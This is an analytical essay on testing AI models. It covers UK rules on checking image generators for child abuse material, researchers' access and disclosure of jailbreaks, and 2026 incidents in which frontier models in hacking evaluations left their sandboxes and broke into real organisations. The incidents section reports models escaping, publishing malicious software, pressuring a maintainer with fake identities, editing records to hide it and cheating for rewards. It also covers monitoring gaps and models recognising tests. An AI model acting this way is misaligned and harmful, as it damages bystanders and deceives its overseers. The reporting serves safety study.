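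By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had made the regulations or authorised a tester, so the ban on testing still seems to be in place more than a year after the announcement. Some delay is understandable, because badly drafted conditions could let illegal images leak. Meanwhile, companies have kept releasing new models, and the law has not required them to wait for the regulations.

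ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) reports that the IWF is calling on companies to evaluate models before release. A company that did so would still have to rely on indirect methods.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

When the government announced the defence, it cited IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. IWF (2025) makes clear that both figures cover only January to October. A report is a webpage containing at least one illegal image or video, and some pages contain many. Other IWF counts give a very different impression:

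| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, January to October | 199 | 426 | +114% |
| Reports, whole year | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos, January to October | 6,459 | 5,560 | −14% |
| Images and videos, whole year | About 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |

The whole-year reports come from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 figure is lower than the figure for the first ten months, so the IWF must have revised its data or counted differently. The 8,029 images and videos come from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the 2024 total in that row is calculated from the 14% rise reported there.

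The type of material also changed, which the totals don't show. The government's factsheet puts the number of AI videos in 2025 at 3,443, and the percentage increase it gives implies there were 13 the year before. If these videos are part of the 8,029, the number of still images fell by about a third. The material was also more severe, with the most serious category making up 56% of the AI material found in the first ten months of 2025, compared with 41% a year earlier. IWF (2026) found more AI abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

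These figures are good evidence that offenders are using AI to make a lot of abuse material, but they don't measure how likely a particular model is to produce it. A count of images is closer to a measure of total harm than of the risk per use. Suppose one model produces an illegal image in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and offenders try it a million times. Another produces one in half of all attempts, but offenders try it only 200 times. Each model produces 100 images, although the second is 5,000 times as likely to produce one on each attempt. The IWF can't calculate a model's rate per attempt because it doesn't know how many attempts failed.

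The count also isn't a very good measure of total harm, because it depends on where analysts look. AISI cites an IWF report that found 3,512 AI images on a single dark-web forum in one month, so searching one more forum could add thousands to a year's total. Images that offenders keep on their own computers may never be counted. Better models could even lower the count, because analysts may mistake the most realistic AI images for photographs.

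A direct test would fill part of this gap, since the tester knows which model produced each result and how many attempts it took. But a pass wouldn't apply to versions of the model that offenders alter after release. AISI accepts that checks on the original model "cannot fully prevent misuse".

### Permission or duty

The defence would allow companies to test their models but wouldn't require them to. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the proposal but said testing "cannot be optional", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). Govender wanted developers to have a legal duty to use the defence.

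The case for a duty to test is that the companies most likely to volunteer are probably those that already take the problem seriously, while others may prefer not to know. The coming offence of possessing or supplying a specialised generator has a defence for people with no reason to suspect what their software is. An ordinary model probably falls outside that offence, but a cautious lawyer might still conclude that it is safer not to test, because a bad result could undermine the defence.

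Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed a different duty in an amendment to the *Crime and Policing Bill*. Online services would have had to assess the risk that people could use them to create abuse images. Services covered by the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom, the regulator, within two working days and then agree on steps to reduce it. A company could do at least some of that assessment without making an illegal image. The duty isn't in the part of the final Act that covers image generators.

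Ministers haven't committed to making these tests compulsory. When an MP asked about compulsory testing for abuse images in February 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By December the government was resisting compulsory tests of advanced models more generally. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This is less of a concern for a narrow check on abuse images, which would probably give foreign companies little reason to avoid Britain.

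A better objection is that forcing every developer to run these tests would mean many more people making and storing illegal images. The government could avoid this by requiring developers to submit their models to a few authorised testers. It would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. Section 111 doesn't require a developer to fix the model or delay its release. British police kept using face-matching software even after a test had shown it was biased. AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn have published a voluntary protocol on reducing misuse, which includes acting on test results.

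### Making illegal images in order to test

The obvious objection to the defence is that testers may create the material that the law exists to suppress. An image can harm a real child whose face appears in it, even if the scene never happened. Images could leak from the laboratory, and the people who check the results may find the work distressing. The memorandum also considers that an authorised tester might seriously break the safety conditions, so the government wants the option of criminal penalties.

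However, an image that a few vetted people see once and then destroy does much less damage than one that offenders trade for years. If testers made 20 images and found a weakness that offenders would have used to make 10,000, the fix would have to prevent more than 0.2% of the later images to meet the earlier condition for a worthwhile trial, *r* > *n*/*N*. This probably overstates the harm of the test, because it counts an image in a secure laboratory as just as harmful as one in circulation.

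It may also overstate the benefit. Offenders who can no longer use one model may switch to another, perhaps one they have trained themselves. The fixed model would then be safer per use, but the total number of abuse images would barely change. The test is most valuable if it protects a popular product that many people would otherwise misuse on impulse, or if developers apply what they learn to many models.

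Some people will think it wrong to create such an image for any purpose. The regulations could meet part of this objection by forbidding testers to use a real child's likeness and by limiting how many images they make and how long they keep them. A complete ban on testing would stop testers from making any of these images, but only offenders would then try out the model's worst abilities.

### The American position

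American developers face much the same problem, and the US doesn't have even an unused power to solve it. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that these exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal laws. A company can promise not to sue outside researchers for other kinds of red-teaming, but it can't exempt anyone from federal criminal law.

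Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour so that companies can test their models without fear of prosecution. There was no sign by early December 2026 that it had done so. A related bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would protect companies that follow guidelines on removing abuse images from their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. It doesn't appear to protect a company that tests what the finished model can produce.

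The US Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw such a letter, and it wouldn't bind state prosecutors.

The gap in American law also limits what Britain can achieve alone, because many of the largest developers are American. A British authorisation would protect a tester only from British charges. An American company might therefore have to run its tests in Britain and keep the images there, since sending them to its engineers in California could be a federal crime.

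## Outside researchers' access to released AI models

In Britain, a criminal law deters companies from checking image generators for child abuse material. Researchers who want to check a released chatbot for other faults must first accept the developer's contract when they open an account. The developer can use that contract to forbid tests, even of a model that millions of people already use.

### What the contracts forbid

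Many of these tests involve jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". They don't define "unsolicited safety testing", which could mean testing OpenAI's models or using them to test somebody else's system. The same policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as nobody uses the results to train a rival model. OpenAI might still treat a researcher's evaluation of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice as an unsolicited safety test.

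OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also forbid individual users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or to extract outputs automatically. The ban on automatic extraction would prevent most large tests from an ordinary ChatGPT account, since few people would copy 3,000 answers by hand.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, forbids users to get around the company's guardrails, for example by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", without "prior authorization from Anthropic". It also asks people to report harmful outputs, so users can report one they find by accident but need permission to look for one. Reports of accidental finds, like the IWF's counts of abuse images, can't show how often a model fails, so measuring that takes deliberate tests.

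Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "manipulating the model to contravene our policies", though Google may make exceptions for scientific work or when the public benefit is large enough. OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case, so each company decides who may test its models in this way.

The usual penalty is losing the account, which may end a researcher's other work with the model. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer whose entire Google account was suspended in a dispute over Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Google has since promised that users who break Antigravity's rules will lose access only to that tool. The developer wasn't a safety researcher, but anyone planning to jailbreak a model from a personal account would have noticed the risk to the whole account.

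### The threat of a lawsuit

A developer could also sue, and American law offers two main grounds besides breach of contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around a technical lock on a copyrighted work.

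Neither law clearly covers asking a chatbot a question designed to trick it, but a graduate student may not want to be the test case. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, when the New York Times sued it over copyright, already alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

The US Justice Department's 2022 promise not to prosecute good-faith security researchers gives outside AI researchers only a little protection. Companies can still sue them, and research on bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

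### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts could cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

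Other researchers limited their testing before they had faced any consequences themselves. Some waited to see how companies treated the first people to try a given kind of test. Some chose milder attacks or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account that anyone could suspend. The contracts may therefore lead outside researchers to test the models that are safest for them to study instead of the models that most need testing.

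This evidence is anecdotal and comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out people who never started their research. The evidence can't show how much research the contracts prevented.

The proposal has two parts. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules. It treats their work as authorised under the hacking law, gives up any claim under Section 1201 and waives the contract terms that would forbid the research. In return, researchers report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service, and if they come across someone's private data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

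Longpre and colleagues argue that an AI company shouldn't have the final say on who acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. Under the proposal, protection would depend on what the researcher did, and the researcher might have to justify it in court.

The second part covers access, because a promise not to sue is little use to someone whose account the company has closed. Companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and would restore accounts they had suspended by mistake. They could do this by letting universities and non-profits vet researchers and issue their access keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. If someone misused a key, the developer could trace it to the organisation responsible. A company that didn't want to give up this much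 control could instead run an appeals process with published criteria and reasons for each decision.

Neither part protects researchers from criminal charges, so testing for child abuse images needs a change in the law, such as the defence Britain has not yet brought into use.

### The Copyright Office's refusal

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to Section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption covering tests of AI "trustworthiness". According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, it would have included research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused the request.

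HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says one reason was that the researchers hadn't shown that Section 1201 significantly deterred them. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that supported the exemption, had cited the many signatures on an open letter as evidence of a chilling effect, but the Office wanted more. Evidence of deterrence is hard to produce because researchers leave few records of work they were afraid to start.

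The other reason was that the Office thought the researchers were blaming the wrong law. Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Office, concluded that their problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The NTIA, a federal agency that the Office must consult, had supported enabling the research.

Supporters still welcomed part of the decision. *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) reports that the Office considered common research techniques lawful under Section 1201. That makes a copyright suit less likely, although a court could disagree. Researchers with a perfect defence under copyright law can still have their accounts suspended for breaking the terms of service, and Perlmutter was probably right that an exemption wouldn't have prevented this.

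By early December 2026, Congress had shown no public sign of taking up the suggestion. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Getting a flaw to the people who can fix it

Even a researcher with permission to test may not know where to send the results. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors, renews the call for a safe harbour and adds three proposals. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

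One proposal is a standard report in which the researcher would name the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. If the flaw is a bad output, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce it.

Companies would also run "flaw bounties", paying rewards for safety problems as they already do for security bugs. Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every organisation it affected, and to the public after a delay. Sharing the reports matters because a method that works on one model often works on others, and the company that hears about it first has little reason to warn its competitors.

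*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, a research organisation, had 53. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with one another. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

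FLARE-AI is a free tool that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advised on its design. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

### Who has adopted the proposals

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, although the authors found the scope unclear. OpenAI's current ban on unsolicited safety testing does not clarify it.

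In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, which is close to what the 2025 paper proposed. It pays for flaws such as those that let hidden instructions hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI handles some of those, such as jailbreaks that pose biological weapons risks, through separate programmes that accept selected applicants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

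Anthropic runs a similar closed programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that participants need Anthropic's consent to reveal even the flaws it has fixed. But they praise its newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Reports are unpaid, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other developers about the same flaw, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

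The open channel came after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5, within days of its launch, because of its cyber capabilities. The suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could find and fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is why the cyber programme is so much more open than the one for weapons.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of dangerous request, and received only an automated reply.

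In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that choose to adopt it. Governments have done less to protect researchers. The EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to describe their internal or external red-teaming to officials, but this requirement doesn't protect outsiders who test the models.

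### The companies' case for limits

Companies have good reasons to restrict these tests. An attacker may type the same request as a researcher and can easily claim to be one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more outside testing, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models. Real credentials don't prove that a request is safe either. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). A general exemption for anyone who claims to be testing would make such cases harder to stop.

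Publishing a flaw can also help people exploit it, and one careless post may put several models at risk if the same method works on all of them. The FLARE-AI team acknowledges that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. Partly for this reason, its tool doesn't store reports by default.

Users' privacy is another concern. A tester looking for leaks may find a stranger's phone number or conversation without that person's consent.

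### Borrowing the rules of software security

Software companies have dealt with similar problems for decades. Since 1988, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of security flaws, warned the affected companies and helped arrange publication after a delay. Companies can use the delay to fix the flaw, and they have a reason to do so quickly because they expect it to be made public.

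A hypothetical example shows why both halves of that bargain matter. Suppose people exploit a jailbreak 1,000 times a month, and the developer would take a year to find it without help. Publishing the jailbreak before it is fixed would raise misuse to 5,000 times a month, and fixing it would end the misuse.

| What happens | Months until the fix | Total misuses |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider looks for the flaw | 12 | 12,000 |
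| A researcher reports it privately and the developer acts | 3 | 3,000 |
| A researcher reports it privately and the developer ignores the report | 12 | 12,000 |
| A researcher publishes at once and the fix takes three months | 3 | 15,000 |
| A researcher publishes at once and the fix takes one month | 1 | 5,000 |

Private reporting works best if the developer acts on the report. If the developer ignores it and an agreement bars the researcher from ever disclosing the findings, the public is no better off than if nobody had tested the model. Immediate publication could then do less harm than permanent secrecy, but only if it forced a quick fix. A private report with a deadline after which the researcher may publish gets most of the benefit with much less danger.

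Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than software bugs, which weakens the comparison with software. A software patch usually removes a bug from every updated copy, so publishing the details 90 days later does limited damage. AI developers may block one wording of a jailbreak but leave a variation that works, or fix one model while a competitor's stays vulnerable. They can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Google has argued that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and don't suit this kind of reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

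They would also publish less than software researchers do. Researchers would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the problem in general terms once it was fixed or a set time had passed. That seems sensible for the most dangerous jailbreaks. There is much less reason to hide prompts that show a chatbot is biased or inaccurate, and other researchers need them to check the result.

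Vetting works fairly well against impostors, particularly if a university does it and can lose its own access over a bad decision. Some dishonest people would still get through, and someone could steal an approved researcher's account. Companies might also approve only friendly researchers, which is a greater danger to public knowledge. Longpre and colleagues heard complaints in 2024 that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. A known outsider with no university post might never get an answer.

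The privacy concern is the easiest to meet, and meeting it doesn't require banning the test. Testers can use their own accounts and delete any personal data they find, and a company can punish those who don't.

### What developers miss

In late 2023, outside researchers asked GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's most widely used models, to repeat a word a thousand times. For certain words, the model repeated the word for a while, then produced gibberish mixed with fragments of its training data, including parts of real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. According to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), the researchers worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before announcing it. Some of them later supported the 2025 proposals for reporting AI flaws.

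Hardly any ordinary user would make that request, so a test based on typical conversations, like OpenAI's simulations of deployment, would probably have missed the flaw. The risk per ordinary use was close to zero, but anyone who knew the trick could repeat it as often as they liked, so the total harm could have been large. Finding such a flaw takes people who try strange things, and thousands of outsiders will try more of them than one company's staff. Outside researchers have also found safeguards that fail in less common languages, and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the retraining services that developers sell.

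When only the developer tests a model, the public also can't compare it with competing models. Each company grades jailbreaks by its own standards, which are often unpublished, and one may treat a flaw as an emergency that another considers minor. Outsiders can't tell how long a fix took or whether it worked. Buyers choosing between chatbots must rely on each company's account of its own product. A regulator that wants to monitor models after release, as Stoica recommends, needs assessors who can test them without asking the developer first.

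## Frontier model tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

Outside researchers need a developer's permission for many tests, but developers and their official partners can switch off a model's safeguards and let it spend hours attacking a practice computer network. In 2026, several of these tests reached real computers, whose owners didn't know about the tests.

All the tests measured how well advanced models could hack. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data on a practice network and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

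| Tester | When it happened | Outsiders affected | When the tester disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By July 2026 | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | Three organisations, and others in a fourth incident | 30 July, and September for the fourth |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | People who maintain or use public software | 4 August |
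| Google | By September 2026 | Three companies | 18 September |

### How the tests reached real systems

OpenAI's models were working on a hacking benchmark in an isolated environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then got into Hugging Face's live systems. Willison (2026) explains that they were looking for the benchmark's answers. The test harmed a bystander, and it would also have given OpenAI a misleading score if nobody had noticed.

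The news led Anthropic to search its own records. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had found three incidents by 24 July. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the machines online.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It then used login details stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's application.

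These incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. A random check of 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of missing all six. Waiting for complaints wouldn't have worked either, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Even the full review missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

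Google's case seems similar. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Gemini model found information online during a test and guessed login details that it believed were part of the exercise. The login details gave it access to three real companies.

Unlike the other testers, AISI gave the models internet access deliberately. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new practice network with an existing one. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

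In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who approves changes to the project, into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt failed because a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

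AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. It discovered the problem on 28 July because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and ended every run within an hour.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same thing elsewhere. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The runs therefore lacked the independence that the usual formulas require. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior, because other agents misbehaved with correct ones.

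### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR had already named three ways a model can be dangerous before release: theft, misuse by staff and the pursuit of unintended goals. Theft is the hardest to undo because withdrawing a model from use doesn't protect its files. METR therefore wants companies to secure their existing models before building more powerful ones.

An AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or persuade people to help it. METR points out that researchers who handle dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology have to take strict precautions from the start. AI companies often develop models in secret, so the public can't object to a risk it doesn't know about.

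The 2026 incidents support METR's argument about when harm can happen, but they don't fit its three routes neatly. Nobody stole a model, and no employee set out to misuse one. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. The models were doing what the testers had asked, but recklessly. AISI also concluded that its agent had attacked strangers to finish the challenge, although recklessness doesn't explain why the agent tried to hide what it had done.

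Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, went further than METR in a 2026 post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote. He expects a capable model with bad goals to do damage during training or internal tests.

This is probably right about catastrophes, since a model could cause one without having millions of users. For more ordinary harms, release still matters a great deal. The known break-ins came from a small number of runs in which testers had told a model to hack something and switched off its safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its July cases. If a company released a model without those safeguards, far more people could use it to attack others.

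Testing usually seems safe because it involves few uses and takes place in a closed setting. In these incidents the setting wasn't closed, and that changes the arithmetic. The earlier condition for a worthwhile trial, *r* > *n*/*N*, assumed that each use in the trial was about as dangerous as each later use. A hacking test can be much more dangerous than ordinary use. Let *q* be the chance of harm in each test run and *p* the chance in each later use. Expected harm is *pN* without the test and *qn* + (1 − *r*)*pN* with it, so the test reduces total harm only if

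*r* > (*q*/*p*) × (*n*/*N*)

As a made-up example, suppose a company runs 100 tests before 10 million ordinary uses. If a test run is no more dangerous than ordinary use, testing is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.001% of the later risk. If each test run is 1,000 times as dangerous, testing has to remove more than 1%, which still seems easy. If each run is 100,000 times as dangerous, testing would only break even if it removed all the later risk.

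Nobody knows the true ratio for these models. It may be high, since AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. But a tester can lower *q* with better containment and closer monitoring, often without running fewer tests.

### The pauses that followed

In response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems whenever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then allowed the work to resume piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

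The company also expanded its monitoring of training and tests. Automated systems now look for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting them. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune, 2026). This could still be too slow for some attacks. Mythos 5's malicious software was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time.

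OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways, and notes that it was the company's second pause in three months.

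During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases like those California requires from self-driving car companies, but for training as well as release. OpenAI acknowledged that developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

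The most lasting change came in October, when OpenAI stopped letting its most advanced models use the live internet during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments that replaced live access. By November, a central system could also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or another system still has to give that order.

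These restrictions have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and admitted to expensive delays in its research. A general pause also delays safety research, so OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests as well. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designed tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of what the two companies did.

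### What a sealed test can miss

AISI left internet access on because it wanted to know what a model could do with the tools a real attacker would have, and the agents needed to download some of those tools. Testing without them could make a dangerous model look harmless.

Testing on the open internet can also save an AI company money, because other people's computers serve as the test material. The testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

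Another problem with a sealed test is that the model may recognise it. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, but it may also behave worse, because it treats its surroundings as fake and its actions as harmless. In the second case, a sealed test would overstate the danger, at least if the model could reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

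AISI examined this in October by recreating its July incident in a simulation. In the original test, Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that it often did so again in the simulation, for invalid reasons. When the researchers asked it directly, the model often said that the attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situations. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026).

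Other companies' models showed similar problems, although Mythos 5 was particularly bad. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model's output states that nothing is real. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 produced much the same excuse in the July incident, when it was dealing with real people.

Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation, but it withdrew that claim in September. Its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but behaved much as before, backing down only when the evidence was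 unmistakable.

In July, Anthropic had also taken some comfort from the research model, the newest of the three, because it had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts, so the original result was probably luck.

Anthropic also built simulations of the incidents and ran its newer models in them:

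| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave a sandbox during coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The differences between models are more informative than the percentages. Another AI system simulated the outside world and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake. Some clues may have been obvious, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if an AI had written them.

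None of Anthropic's current models attacked a simulated Hugging Face in a simplified version of OpenAI's incident. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that how a company trains a model can make such attacks more likely, though OpenAI's own models might have behaved differently in the same simulation.

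AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether this is because the models are better trained or because they have become better at noticing tests. If they are noticing tests, they might behave worse when nobody seems to be watching.

The evidence so far is mixed. In AISI's replay, the newer models said more often that they were being tested, but in Anthropic's simulations they were less likely than Mythos 5 to decide that the situation was fake. These findings may be compatible, because the simulations were different and a model can suspect a test without concluding that nobody can get hurt. Another simulation that the models might recognise won't settle the question.

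Replaying real incidents avoids part of this problem, since the record contains what the real internet sent back. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, it held back in about 23% of replays. Mythos 5.1 held back in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But at the equivalent points in the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back. These replays covered only the next step, and the newer models were in the odd position of continuing what another model had started. Testers also have to wait for an incident to replay or find a safer way to record the real internet.

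### Banning a test and containing it

A government could respond to these incidents by forbidding developers to test whether their models can hack. That would have prevented all of the incidents, but it would also have hidden the behaviour that AISI and Anthropic found, while the companies kept the same models on their computers and perhaps let staff use them. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, so it tightened its monitoring of the model. Without tests, OpenAI would have had little basis for that decision.

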